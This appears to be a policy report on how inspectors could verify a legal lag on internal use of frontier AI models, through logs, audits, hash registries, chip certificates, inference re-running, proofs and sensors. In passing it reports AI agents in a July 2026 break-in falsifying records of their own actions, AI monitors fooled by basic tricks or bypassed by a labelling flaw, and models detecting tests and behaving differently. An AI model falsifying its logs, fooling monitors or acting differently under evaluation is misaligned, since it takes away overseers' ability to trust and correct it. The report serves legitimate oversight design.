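Suppose a covered developer finishes a large model on 10 March 2028. On 20 May, the training run for its successor keeps crashing. An engineer gives the March model the error logs, and in two hours it finds the faulty setting. The engineer corrects one line and the run continues.

This would be lawful under a 60-day lag, which ended on 9 May. A 90-day lag would last until 8 June, so the developer would have broken the rule if debugging counts as AI research. It probably does, since the model did an engineer's work on frontier training. The developer could reply that the correction restored the run without materially improving it. If the developer had fine-tuned the model on 15 April, even a 60-day lag, counted from that date, would have had 25 days left.

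A capability freeze would restrict models by ability, regardless of date. Suppose the law barred any model that scored above 150 on an agreed test of research skill, and a model scored 147 in March but 153 in May, after engineers gave it better tools. An inspector could tell whether the model was barred only if the law stated which tools belonged in the test and whether a later score replaced an earlier one.

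A public-release rule would raise the separate question of whether two versions of a model count as the same model. Suppose the developer released the model on 2 May, after extra training to make it refuse dangerous requests, but the engineer used the original March weights. The engineer complied if the law treats both versions as one model, and broke the rule if it treats each set of weights separately. In the second case, the inspector would have to find out which of the two files ran on 20 May.

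## What could records and inspectors inside a company establish?

A company is easiest to inspect when the regulator knows about it and the law requires it to cooperate. Inspectors can then rely mostly on documents and people, as regulators of banks, nuclear plants and chemical factories already do. These methods could catch careless breaches of a restriction and some deliberate ones, but they are much weaker at showing that a company's records are complete.

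Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five for checking what known chips are doing. The other three aim to prevent the development or spread of dangerous models and methods. Scher orders each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, and says that some mechanisms aren't ready to use.

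Scher wrote the catalogue for a treaty that would ban certain research, no matter who does it. Some of its methods work less well for verifying a deployment lag, because the same code may be lawful or unlawful depending on which model wrote it.

Suppose an engineer used a model finished on 10 March 2028 to repair a training run on 20 May, during a 90-day lag. An inspector arrives in June and wants to know how the engineer found the fault.

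### Logs of internal model use

The most useful document would be a log of every job the company's chips ran. Larsen and Dean propose one that records, depending on the kind of work, who started the job, when it ran, on which chips, with which model and data, and whether the results were used in training. For some jobs it would also keep a transcript.

In the May example, the log would name the engineer and the March model, and the transcript would contain error messages from the new training run. If accurate, the entry would prove the breach. The inspector could also compare it with other records, such as the history of changes to the training code, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists among the evidence an auditor should see. That history would show when the engineer corrected the faulty line. If it showed a correction but the log showed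 no use of a model, the inspector could ask how the engineer found the fault. But people also find faults by hand, so the mismatch would prove little.

Scher thinks recordkeeping would be easier to introduce than resident inspectors but would give weaker evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the precedent: it requires member states to declare relevant activities and give inspectors access to facility records. A company could also keep its records in a cryptographically signed ledger, which would reveal later changes. The ledger couldn't show that an entry was originally true, and linking an entry to the weights that actually ran would require technical means such as hashes.

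Even a company that wants complete logs may not have them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because software environments had reset or runs had ended early. The agents had also learned to falsify records of their own actions, which affected about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. A gap in a log is therefore weak evidence that the company hid something, and a company that did hide something could blame a technical fault.

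### How many jobs must an inspector check?

A large developer's log might have millions of entries, so an inspector would check a random sample. If a share p of the logged jobs used a barred model, the chance that a sample of n jobs includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the jobs used a barred model, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% did, the same 300 checks give a 26% chance, and the inspector needs about 3,000 for 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of jobs that used a barred model.

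The formula assumes that the inspector chooses the jobs and recognises every barred one. If 1% of jobs are barred and the inspector recognises only half of those, 300 checks give a 78% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires about 600 checks.

An inspector can save effort by focusing on the jobs where a breach would matter most. Suppose a log of a million jobs includes 1,000 that used a barred model, and all of those are among the 50,000 jobs connected with the next model's training. The rate in that smaller group is 2%, so 150 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

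If an inspector checks 3,000 logged jobs and finds no breach, they can be 95% confident that barred models did less than about 0.1% of the jobs in the log. But a log of a million jobs could still contain nearly 1,000 breaches, and any one of them could have rescued a stalled training run.

This arithmetic applies only to jobs that the company logged. Suppose the company logged a million lawful jobs and also ran 10,000 with a barred model on machines that kept no log. An inspector who read every log entry would find none of the barred jobs. To discover them, the inspector would need evidence from outside the log.

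### Compute-allocation reports

One such source is a count of the company's chips. An auditor can multiply the number of chips by the hours in a month and compare the result with the hours in the log. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends this kind of accounting to help auditors judge whether a company has important AI systems they haven't assessed.

Larsen and Dean would base public reports on the same records. The company would log its work, convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. It would then publish the share of its computing power that went to each use, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

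These reports suit a compute cap better than a lag, because they could expose a hidden training run on a tenth of a company's chips but not one afternoon's debugging. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of computing power is idle because chips are spare, out of service or newly installed, which would be about 5 million chip-hours for this company. If the March model ran on 32 chips for two hours to find the fault, it used 64 chip-hours. Nearly 79,000 such repairs would fit into the hours that the company reported as idle.

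The closest precedent is nuclear accounting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks declared nuclear material through facilities and combines this with inspections, remote surveillance and satellite images. Inspectors can weigh uranium again but can't go back and measure what a chip did, so the company has to record the work as it happens. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite METR's finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power, so some might have to build better tracking systems before a law could rely on them.

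### Registered research plans

A regulator could require a company to register its research plans in advance, including the models it intends to use, so that someone could point out when a planned experiment relied on a model whose lag had not ended. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental breaches. Registration would also make deliberate breaches harder to excuse, since a company that ran an unregistered project couldn't easily say it had misunderstood the rule.

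A registered plan is evidence of what the company meant to do, but much of the help AI gives researchers is unplanned. Nobody would have registered the repair on 20 May, because nobody knew the run would crash. The company could register a general category, such as debugging with approved models, but the inspector would learn little from that about a particular case.

American universities already review research on human subjects in advance, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews plans for clinical trials. Both processes are slow by the standards of AI research, where an agent may start a new experiment within minutes. Scher suggests automating the review.

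### Signed statements and interviews

Scher also proposes that at least five employees in different parts of a company regularly sign statements attesting that no forbidden research is under way or planned. The proposal is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies to personally certify financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false statements.

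Signed statements are easy to collect, and they make particular people answerable for the claim. To lie, a company would need several employees to risk punishment or would have to keep them ignorant. Scher thinks such statements would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They also work poorly when the signers don't know what happened. The head of a research division could honestly sign in June without having heard about the repair. A narrower statement from the leader of the training team, that nobody on the team used the March model between 10 March and 8 June, would be more informative because the leader would have to ask the team before signing.

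Inspectors could then interview the people who signed and others who didn't. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Scher lists interviews as one way to find secret projects, but they would be at least as useful inside a known company. Inspectors could ask several engineers separately how the team fixed the run and compare their answers with the log.

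People forget details and may be afraid to contradict their employer. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that employees may tell on-site reviewers things in informal conversation that they wouldn't put in a formal document, including concerns they haven't raised with management. Whistleblower protections would make such conversations safer.

### Automated review of code and experiments

Scher's highest-ranked method for declared organisations is to have an AI system read all their production and research code, and perhaps also their experiment logs and research documents. The system could report only possible breaches to human inspectors, who wouldn't need to see the rest. Programmers already use automated tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and Scher expects that developers could adapt some of them.

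Such a reviewer could often recognise that code was for frontier training, but it usually couldn't tell whether the code had been written by a person, last year's model or this year's model. It would be more helpful in checking jobs that openly used the new model for a permitted purpose. For example, if the log described a job as safety testing, the reviewer could look for signs that the results had gone into the next model's training data.

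A reviewer would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose the new model does a million jobs that the company labels as permitted, of which 1,000 are really frontier research. A reviewer that catches all 1,000 but wrongly flags 1% of the lawful jobs would produce 9,990 false alarms for people to sort through, about ten for every real breach.

Inspectors would also need to know that the review covered all the code and that nobody could fool the reviewer. When METR first tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, in March 2026, basic tricks reliably fooled the AI monitors, even when METR warned them about the attack. Those monitors were looking for harmful behaviour by agents rather than breaches of a research rule, but a reviewer built on similar models could have the same weakness.

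Scher's other mechanisms for declared organisations would mostly support those above. The table leaves out two that concern chip design and manufacture, which matter only if a law also restricts chip research.

| Mechanism | What it could contribute | Main limitation | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software on work devices | A record of the tools each researcher used | Misses personal devices and intrudes on privacy | Companies use similar software to prevent data leaks |
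| Controlled workplaces | Fewer opportunities to use models outside the logged systems | Disrupts ordinary research | Governments use secure rooms for classified work |
| Review before publication | A check on results before they spread | Misses results that the company keeps secret | American law classifies nuclear weapon designs by default |
| Tests for unexplained gains in ability | A reason to investigate | Doesn't reveal what caused the gain | Outside evaluators already test some models |
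| Staff training | Fewer accidental breaches | Provides no evidence of compliance by itself | American contractors with security clearances must train staff to recognise insider threats |

### Inspectors who work inside the company

An inspector who visits once a year depends heavily on what the company chooses to show. A resident inspector can watch how people work, learn which records to ask for, and follow up when an answer doesn't make sense. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

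METR's March 2026 test at Anthropic illustrates the advantage. One METR employee had access for three weeks to part of the company's system for monitoring its agents. The system missed agents that other agents had started, and a labelling flaw could exclude an agent's activity from monitoring altogether. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A similar flaw in a log of model use could accidentally leave barred jobs out of the sample.

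Outsiders' access has grown quickly. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied on existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove a few categories of information from them, such as customer data and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

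Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the July break-in. The company has since extended monitoring to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

Access lets evaluators compare a company's public statements with what it says internally. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version of Anthropic's August report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". But in its November assessment, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine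 it.

Evaluators checking a deployment lag would have a narrower question to answer than how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would be a good first test. METR's staff could establish when the company last changed a model's weights, sample the jobs that ran over the next two weeks and interview the research teams. They could then publish how many jobs they checked, how many breaches they found and what share of chip-hours they couldn't account for, without revealing any research methods.

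Inspecting several companies continuously would take many skilled people. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in but stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse. They gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and spent about $400,000 on computing. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems.

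Even a large team of inspectors might not uncover determined deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits, in which only the highest level is designed to detect active deception. That level combines surprise inspections with hardware tests and continuous monitoring, and the scheme's designers call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

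### Who chooses the inspectors?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR because of conflicts of interest.

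Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. Those terms answer part of the criticism by denying Anthropic a veto over reports. METR was not paid for its November assessment, but it did depend on free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly to analyse data. The objection about authority still stands because the arrangement is voluntary, so inspectors could lose access by asking awkward questions, which puts them in a much weaker position than inspectors protected by law.

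The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, would address some of these problems. It calls for evaluators that the company doesn't own or govern, that have no other significant business with it, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. It also recommends that each company use several evaluator organisations, so that the public can see where the evaluators disagree.

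AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would take the choice away from companies by having the state assign embedded evaluators to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). That threshold is a tenth of SB 27's, so nearly every company subject to SB 27's lag would probably have evaluators on site. All frontier developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, and hopes and expects it to pass in a similar form. The bill was introduced on 7 December 2026 and was not law as of 9 December.

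The summary of AB 1 describes the evaluators' job as independent oversight and doesn't mention SB 27's lag. If the legislature passed both bills, it could give the evaluators an explicit duty to check the lag and a right to see the logs, code history and chip records they would need. Without that duty and right, a company could argue that the evaluators had no authority to examine its choice of research tools.

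### Trade secrets and employees' privacy

Anthropic says it can't publish some information, such as computing and training details, because competitors could use it. An inspector checking a lag would need this kind of information. A list of training jobs could reveal that a company was about to finish a new model, and a few lines of code could reveal a method that took years to find.

Other industries have ways to let outsiders see secrets without taking them away. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms at the bank they are examining, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts may have to read the other side's source code on a secured computer, without removing copies and with each visit logged. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues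 suggest similar rules for AI evaluators, and point out that a company's own employees may be free to join a competitor immediately.

Public reports can leave out sensitive details. In their paper on disclosure, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public high-level summaries, delaying some facts until they matter less to competitors, and sending the rest to regulators in confidence. The public would then have to trust the inspector's conclusion, so the inspector's independence would matter more.

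Companies also worry that an inspection report could expose them to legal action. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If inspections are voluntary, a company that accepts them takes on legal risks that its competitors avoid by refusing. A law requiring all of them to accept inspections would remove that disadvantage. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before evaluators published their findings. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to volunteer, but it would make a mandatory inspection nearly worthless.

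Employees have their own reasons to object, since the log of research jobs could also include their questions to an internal model about an illness, a pay dispute or how to report a manager. Scher warns that governments could misuse monitoring for surveillance or political repression, and suggests systems that show material to a human reviewer only when an automated check flags it. A company could also let staff mark conversations as private, but someone might use that label to hide forbidden research. Inspectors would still need to check a few of those conversations, perhaps through a reviewer allowed to report only whether they contained AI research.

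## Could technical means prove which model was run?

When a company logs that it used last year's model, the entry is only as reliable as the company. Several techniques could link a piece of work to a particular set of weights without relying on the company's word. The simplest is filing hashes with an auditor, which needs no new technology. In 2026, researchers also made quick progress on proving that a given output came from a given model. Proving that no other model was used for any of the work is much harder, and no method can yet do that for a use as small as repairing one training run.

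### Registering a checkpoint

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers the clearest proposal for a lag that a machine could check. The developer files a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. Nobody at the company may then use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing or further training until X calendar days after the filing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to find.

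A typical hash is a string of 64 characters computed from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights, so the developer can file it without giving away anything valuable.

Suppose the wait is 90 days and the developer files the hash of its new model on 10 March 2028. The auditor records the date, and the wait ends on 8 June. Every research job must come with evidence of the hash of the model that did the work. The job was lawful if the developer had filed that hash at least 90 days earlier or if the job was safety testing. Otherwise, it was a breach. The repair of the training run on 20 May would fail this check, because only 71 days had passed since the filing.

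Under SB 27, the lag runs from the last change to the weights, and the date of that change could be disputed. Counting from the filing avoids this problem, because a developer can't backdate a filing and filing late only lengthens its own wait. A model registered on 1 April would not become available until 30 June. A filed hash would also help under SB 27's rule, since it proves that these exact weights existed by the filing date and so were last changed no later than that.

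The waiting period runs separately for each checkpoint, so a developer that filed one every week could give its researchers a new one every week, each X days old. annawang thinks the wait should not also block the training of the next checkpoint. If it did, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and untried improvements would pile up.

The scheme depends on models' abilities as well as dates. It covers a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and it exempts models below a minimum level of ability. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. The auditor would therefore need to measure ability, which is difficult. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage.

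### What a hash leaves open

The auditor holds only the hash, a string of characters. The weights stay on the developer's machines, where anyone with access can run them during the wait. The hash doesn't show whether anyone did, and it gives no information about models that the developer never registered.

Harmless changes can also make an old, permitted model look unregistered. Rounding its weights, for example, gives it a new hash. The developer could file a hash for each such version, and the auditor could repeat the rounding to confirm that it produces the same file.

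Under a capability freeze, the auditor would also need to know which instructions and tools the model used, and a hash of the weights doesn't cover those. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, compares AI with operating systems, for which reproducible builds are now normal. Outsiders can rebuild an operating system from its source code and check that the hashes match. Tang notes that outsiders can't confirm that the AI system an auditor tested is the one they are using, or that the auditor's transcript is complete.

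### Certificates signed by the chip

A registry is useful only if there is a way to check that the chips are running the registered weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that could each provide evidence largely independently of the others. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

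Baker and colleagues designed these layers for rules on projects that run thousands of chips for months. They warn that small uses could fall within the margin of error of power sensors, and that too few people need to know about a small use for interviews or whistleblowers to reveal it reliably. Of these layers, only chip features and network taps might work for small uses. This is a serious limitation for verifying a deployment lag, which a company could break with 32 chips in two hours.

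A chip could certify its own work. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that it is running approved system software. That software computes the hash of the weights it loads and, when the job ends, uses the key to sign a certificate linking that hash to the input and the output. The auditor can check the signature and look up the hash in the registry. If the software also prevented anyone from skipping or deleting certificates, they would form a complete record of the chip's work.

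Some of the technology needed to prove which model was run already exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, in which a chip runs an agreed program on private data and signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. Developers have also published the code for a limited form of workload certificate. But according to Baker and colleagues, no one has yet solved the problem of recognising weights that a company has deliberately disguised.

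They also doubt that current chips are secure enough. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading manufacturers' security features, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Much of this pessimism concerns agreements between rival states. A law like SB 27 would have to guard against cheating by a company, which is easier than guarding against cheating by a state. Inspectors could visit the data centers, and tampering with the chips would require several employees to take part in a fraud. Most developers also buy chips from a supplier they don't control, although Google designs its own.

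### Re-running recorded work

An auditor can test a record without trusting the developer's chips by rerunning the registered model. If the log lists last year's model as the source of an answer, the auditor loads the weights that match last year's hash, supplies the same input and compares the results. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a trusted cluster for random pieces of a developer's work. The auditor would protect its machines from tampering, and the developer would make sure that no secrets leaked.

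However, the same model can give different answers to the same input. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can vary from run to run. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which a model received one input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though its settings should have made it choose the most likely continuation every time. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs matched the original exactly.

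Comparing whole answers is a poor test because one small difference can change the rest of an answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a better test. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and choose each token partly at random. The auditor feeds the entire recorded text through the model at once, uses the recorded random seed to work out which token the model would have chosen at each position, and counts how many differ from the recorded tokens. This is also much faster than generating the answer again.

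Suppose that rounding causes mismatches at 1% of positions when the log is honest, and that a different model would cause them at 10%. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the auditor would expect about 10 mismatches if the log is honest and 100 if a different model was run, which are easy to tell apart. A lightly retrained copy of the registered model might produce mismatches at only 1.2% of positions, and the auditor would then need about 22,500 tokens before the excess reached three standard deviations. Detecting such copies matters because retraining restarts the waiting period under a deployment lag, even when it hardly changes the output.

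*DiFR* argues that random checks can give high confidence in a whole service because a systematic fault will appear throughout its output. An auditor would quickly catch a developer that secretly used a barred model for all its research, but would probably miss one that used it only once. Re-running also tests only the work that the developer recorded.

### Proofs that don't reveal the weights

Re-running a job requires loading the model's weights, the developer's most valuable secret, onto another machine. Cryptographic proofs avoid this. The developer commits to a set of weights, much as it would by filing a hash, and then produces a proof that those weights generated a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

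Producing such proofs has been extremely slow. *Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by proving only a sample of a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Even so, registering a model with 70 billion weights took about 5.4 hours, and running it once and proving the result took about 13.9 hours. Checking the proof took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor. A sample should expose a completely different model, because every layer would differ, but it could miss a model that differed in only a few layers.

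Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster system that uses a kind of proof called a zkSNARK, and suggested that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), FlashProve can prove the output of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens a second on a single H100 chip.

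At that speed, one chip could prove about 9.5 million tokens a day. If a developer's research agents wrote a trillion tokens a day, the developer would need about 105,000 chips to prove everything but only about 1,050 to prove a random 1%. The auditor would have to choose the sample after the developer had committed to its records. Otherwise, the developer could prepare proofs for only the convenient records.

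Anthropic has released FlashProve's code, so outsiders can check it for flaws. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of the work as "intermediate progress". Faster proofs would prove which model wrote a given answer, but they would not reveal answers the developer kept to itself.

### Watching the cables and the power supply

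To find work a developer hasn't declared, an auditor needs evidence the developer doesn't produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the developer stored the traffic. The auditor could later pick any hash and demand the matching data, which a separate secure facility would check, for example by re-running the job.

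A developer that had used a barred model would have to either hand over incriminating data or fail to produce data that matched. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the device sent, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The device would also overwrite adjustable details of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as its exact timing.

This could expose even a small undeclared use if its results left the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the boundary don't prevent hidden work inside the data centre. If an agent repaired a training run in its own data centre on 20 May, the correction might never cross a tapped cable. Taps between the chips would capture more traffic, but they would work only if the auditor could decrypt it, and Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to require redesigned hardware.

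Cankaya and colleagues have published a design intended for data centres with 100,000 chips or more, but have not yet tested it at that scale. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The developer would also have to store its traffic for as long as the auditor might ask for it.

Sensors on the power supply collect less information but are easier to add. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained a detector only on the permitted activities, answering requests and sitting idle, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The detector found all 188 episodes of training Kimpson had hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8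 hours of permitted work.

If every chip in a data centre of 100,000 produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face about 270,000 a day. The real rate could be quite different, since one alarm is too few to estimate it from. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it. The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test the detector with work they know is forbidden, but this exposes only some faults.

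Kimpson describes two earlier studies that used classifiers to distinguish training from inference. The classifiers were right 97% and 98% of the time in ordinary conditions, but the detection rate for some kinds of disguised training fell to about 50%, and in one case to 43%.

All three studies looked for hidden training, whereas a company that breaks a deployment lag is usually running inference. Kimpson did not test whether the current reveals which of two similar models is answering, and the difference may be too small to measure. A sensor could still show that a chip the company had reported as idle was busy, since idle and working chips looked very different in Kimpson's recordings. That would make it harder to hide research in hours that a compute-allocation report lists as idle. But it would not help if the company's researchers got answers from the new model on a chip that was openly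 running it for customers.

### What could be ready by April 2027?

Developers could start filing hashes on the day SB 27's lag is due to begin, because a short program can compute them. Auditors could also begin re-running samples of recorded work, but without a trusted cluster they would have to use the developer's own machines, under supervision, which would give weaker assurance.

The rest would take longer. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview of the field by David (in Somerville) from 1 December 2026, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. Its author does not claim to be an expert, but specialists broadly agree. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems.

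Estimates of the time needed vary widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* expects that sophisticated on-chip features would take a few years to develop and install in enough of the world's chips. For verification between states, it reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A domestic law would require less than verification between states, but even the two-year estimate would miss SB 27's starting date by more than a year and a half.

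More money and practical testing might shorten the wait. IFP recommends that the US government and industry set up a consortium to build prototypes, shared test hardware and one fully verifiable data centre, and to run prize competitions. The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on these methods, counted just over 100 researchers and engineers.

### Reading prompts for signs of AI research

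Even if the auditor could prove that the March model ran on 20 May, the developer might answer that it was serving a customer or testing the model's safety, both of which SB 27 permits. The auditor would also need evidence of what the model was used for.

The most direct evidence is the content of the work. Scher suggests running classifiers (AI systems that sort text into categories) on all of a model's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools. AI companies already use classifiers to block forbidden requests. Scher expects it would be fairly easy to add AI research to what they check for, but hard to convince an outside inspector that the classifier had seen everything.

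A classifier does better when it reads a whole session. Suppose it recognises 30% of individual research requests. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one request in more than 99.9% of research sessions containing 20 such requests. But if it also wrongly flagged 1% of innocent requests, it would flag about 18% of innocent sessions of the same length. Inspectors would have to tolerate many false alarms, or require more evidence before acting and so miss some real breaches.

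Context would reduce the errors. A request to explain a crash looks like AI research if it comes from the training team's account and includes the logs of a frontier training run. People or AI agents could still describe the work misleadingly, just as users already disguise requests to get past safety filters.

An auditor could also try to infer a job's purpose from indirect signs. Scher mentions the chips' power use, the flow of data to and from memory, and the organisation running the job. Cloud companies use similar signs to detect customers who secretly mine cryptocurrency. This would work best for a law that banned all new training, because chips behave differently during training and inference. Scher thinks most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be harder to apply this way. SB 27 might be hard to check, for example, because a chip could behave identically whether the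 model was writing code for a bank or for the next training run.

Reading every prompt would expose trade secrets, customers' data and employees' private questions. Confidential computing offers some protection, because the developer and the auditor could both inspect the classifier's code, run it on the private text and see only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks recent chips can already support some checks of this kind, though probably not securely against every government. Letting the developer inspect the code also involves a trade-off, because, as Baker and colleagues say of tests in general, the more the developer knows about a test, the easier it becomes to cheat.

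### Chips that run only approved models

The auditor could require chips that block prohibited models, instead of checking afterwards which model ran. The chips could enforce a list of permitted models, a list of forbidden ones or a maximum size. Scher thinks a list of permitted models is better because dangerous abilities are hard to rule out. Under a deployment lag, the auditor could add each model's hash to that list when the model's waiting period ended.

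SB 27's permitted uses would complicate this, because the same chip would have to run a new model for one purpose and block it for another, and it can't detect who will use an answer. A developer could reserve some machines for its researchers and lock only those to the approved list. The auditor would then need to check that no researcher was using the service meant for customers instead.

A training run changes a model's weights thousands of times, and reinforcement learning uses each new version to generate text. A list of fixed hashes can't cover the machines that do this, so the auditor would need another way to monitor them.

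Scher compares approved lists to digital rights management, the cryptographic locks that media companies use to prevent unapproved copying, and notes that these locks have a poor record. The comparison is apt because both kinds of lock have to work on equipment owned by the people they restrict. But one person who breaks the lock on a film can give copies to millions of others, whereas a developer that broke the lock on its chips would have to keep doing so in buildings that inspectors could enter. An imperfect lock on AI chips could therefore still be useful.

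Baker and colleagues also warn that because a lock enforces the rule as well as checking it, whoever controls the list could shut down a company's chips for other reasons. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Unexplained gains in ability

If forbidden research makes models better, a sudden improvement might reveal it. Scher proposes that outside evaluators look for gains that a developer's declared work can't explain. This check would be most informative under a treaty that restricted both computing power and research, since models' abilities should then stay roughly level.

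Under a deployment lag, a company's models should still improve, but more slowly. The evaluator would need to know how fast they would improve if the company obeyed the rule, and Scher notes that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources used to build it. In the earlier worked example, a nine-month lag slowed the overall improvement of a company's models by about 20%. METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress was at least that uncertain, with a confidence interval that reached 21% below the central estimate. Even with unusually good access, an evaluator might be unable to tell a company that obeyed the lag from one that ignored it completely, and would not be able to detect a single forbidden repair.

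A large gain could also have a lawful cause, as the competing explanations for the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss illustrate.

Steady scores would not prove that a company complied either, because evaluators see only the models they receive, and some models can detect a test and behave differently. Scher concludes that test results can justify further investigation but can't prove a breach. An inspector could reasonably use a surprising score to decide which logs to read first.

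The table groups the methods by what they would help establish: which model ran, what it was used for, or whether the inspector has seen all such use.

| Method | What it helps to establish | Readiness in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash registration | Which model: fixes its identity and minimum age | Usable now | Doesn't show whether anyone ran the model |
| Certificates signed by chips | Which model; also completeness if every chip must issue them | Limited versions exist; full systems probably need years | Chip security has a poor record |
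| Re-running recorded work | Which model | Tested in research; usable on samples with supervision | Covers only recorded work and struggles with near-copies |
| Cryptographic proofs | Which model | Working code since November 2026 | The developer chooses which answers to reveal |
| Network taps | Completeness; also which model, when combined with re-running | Design stage; a demonstration might take months | Boundary taps miss work that stays inside the data centre |
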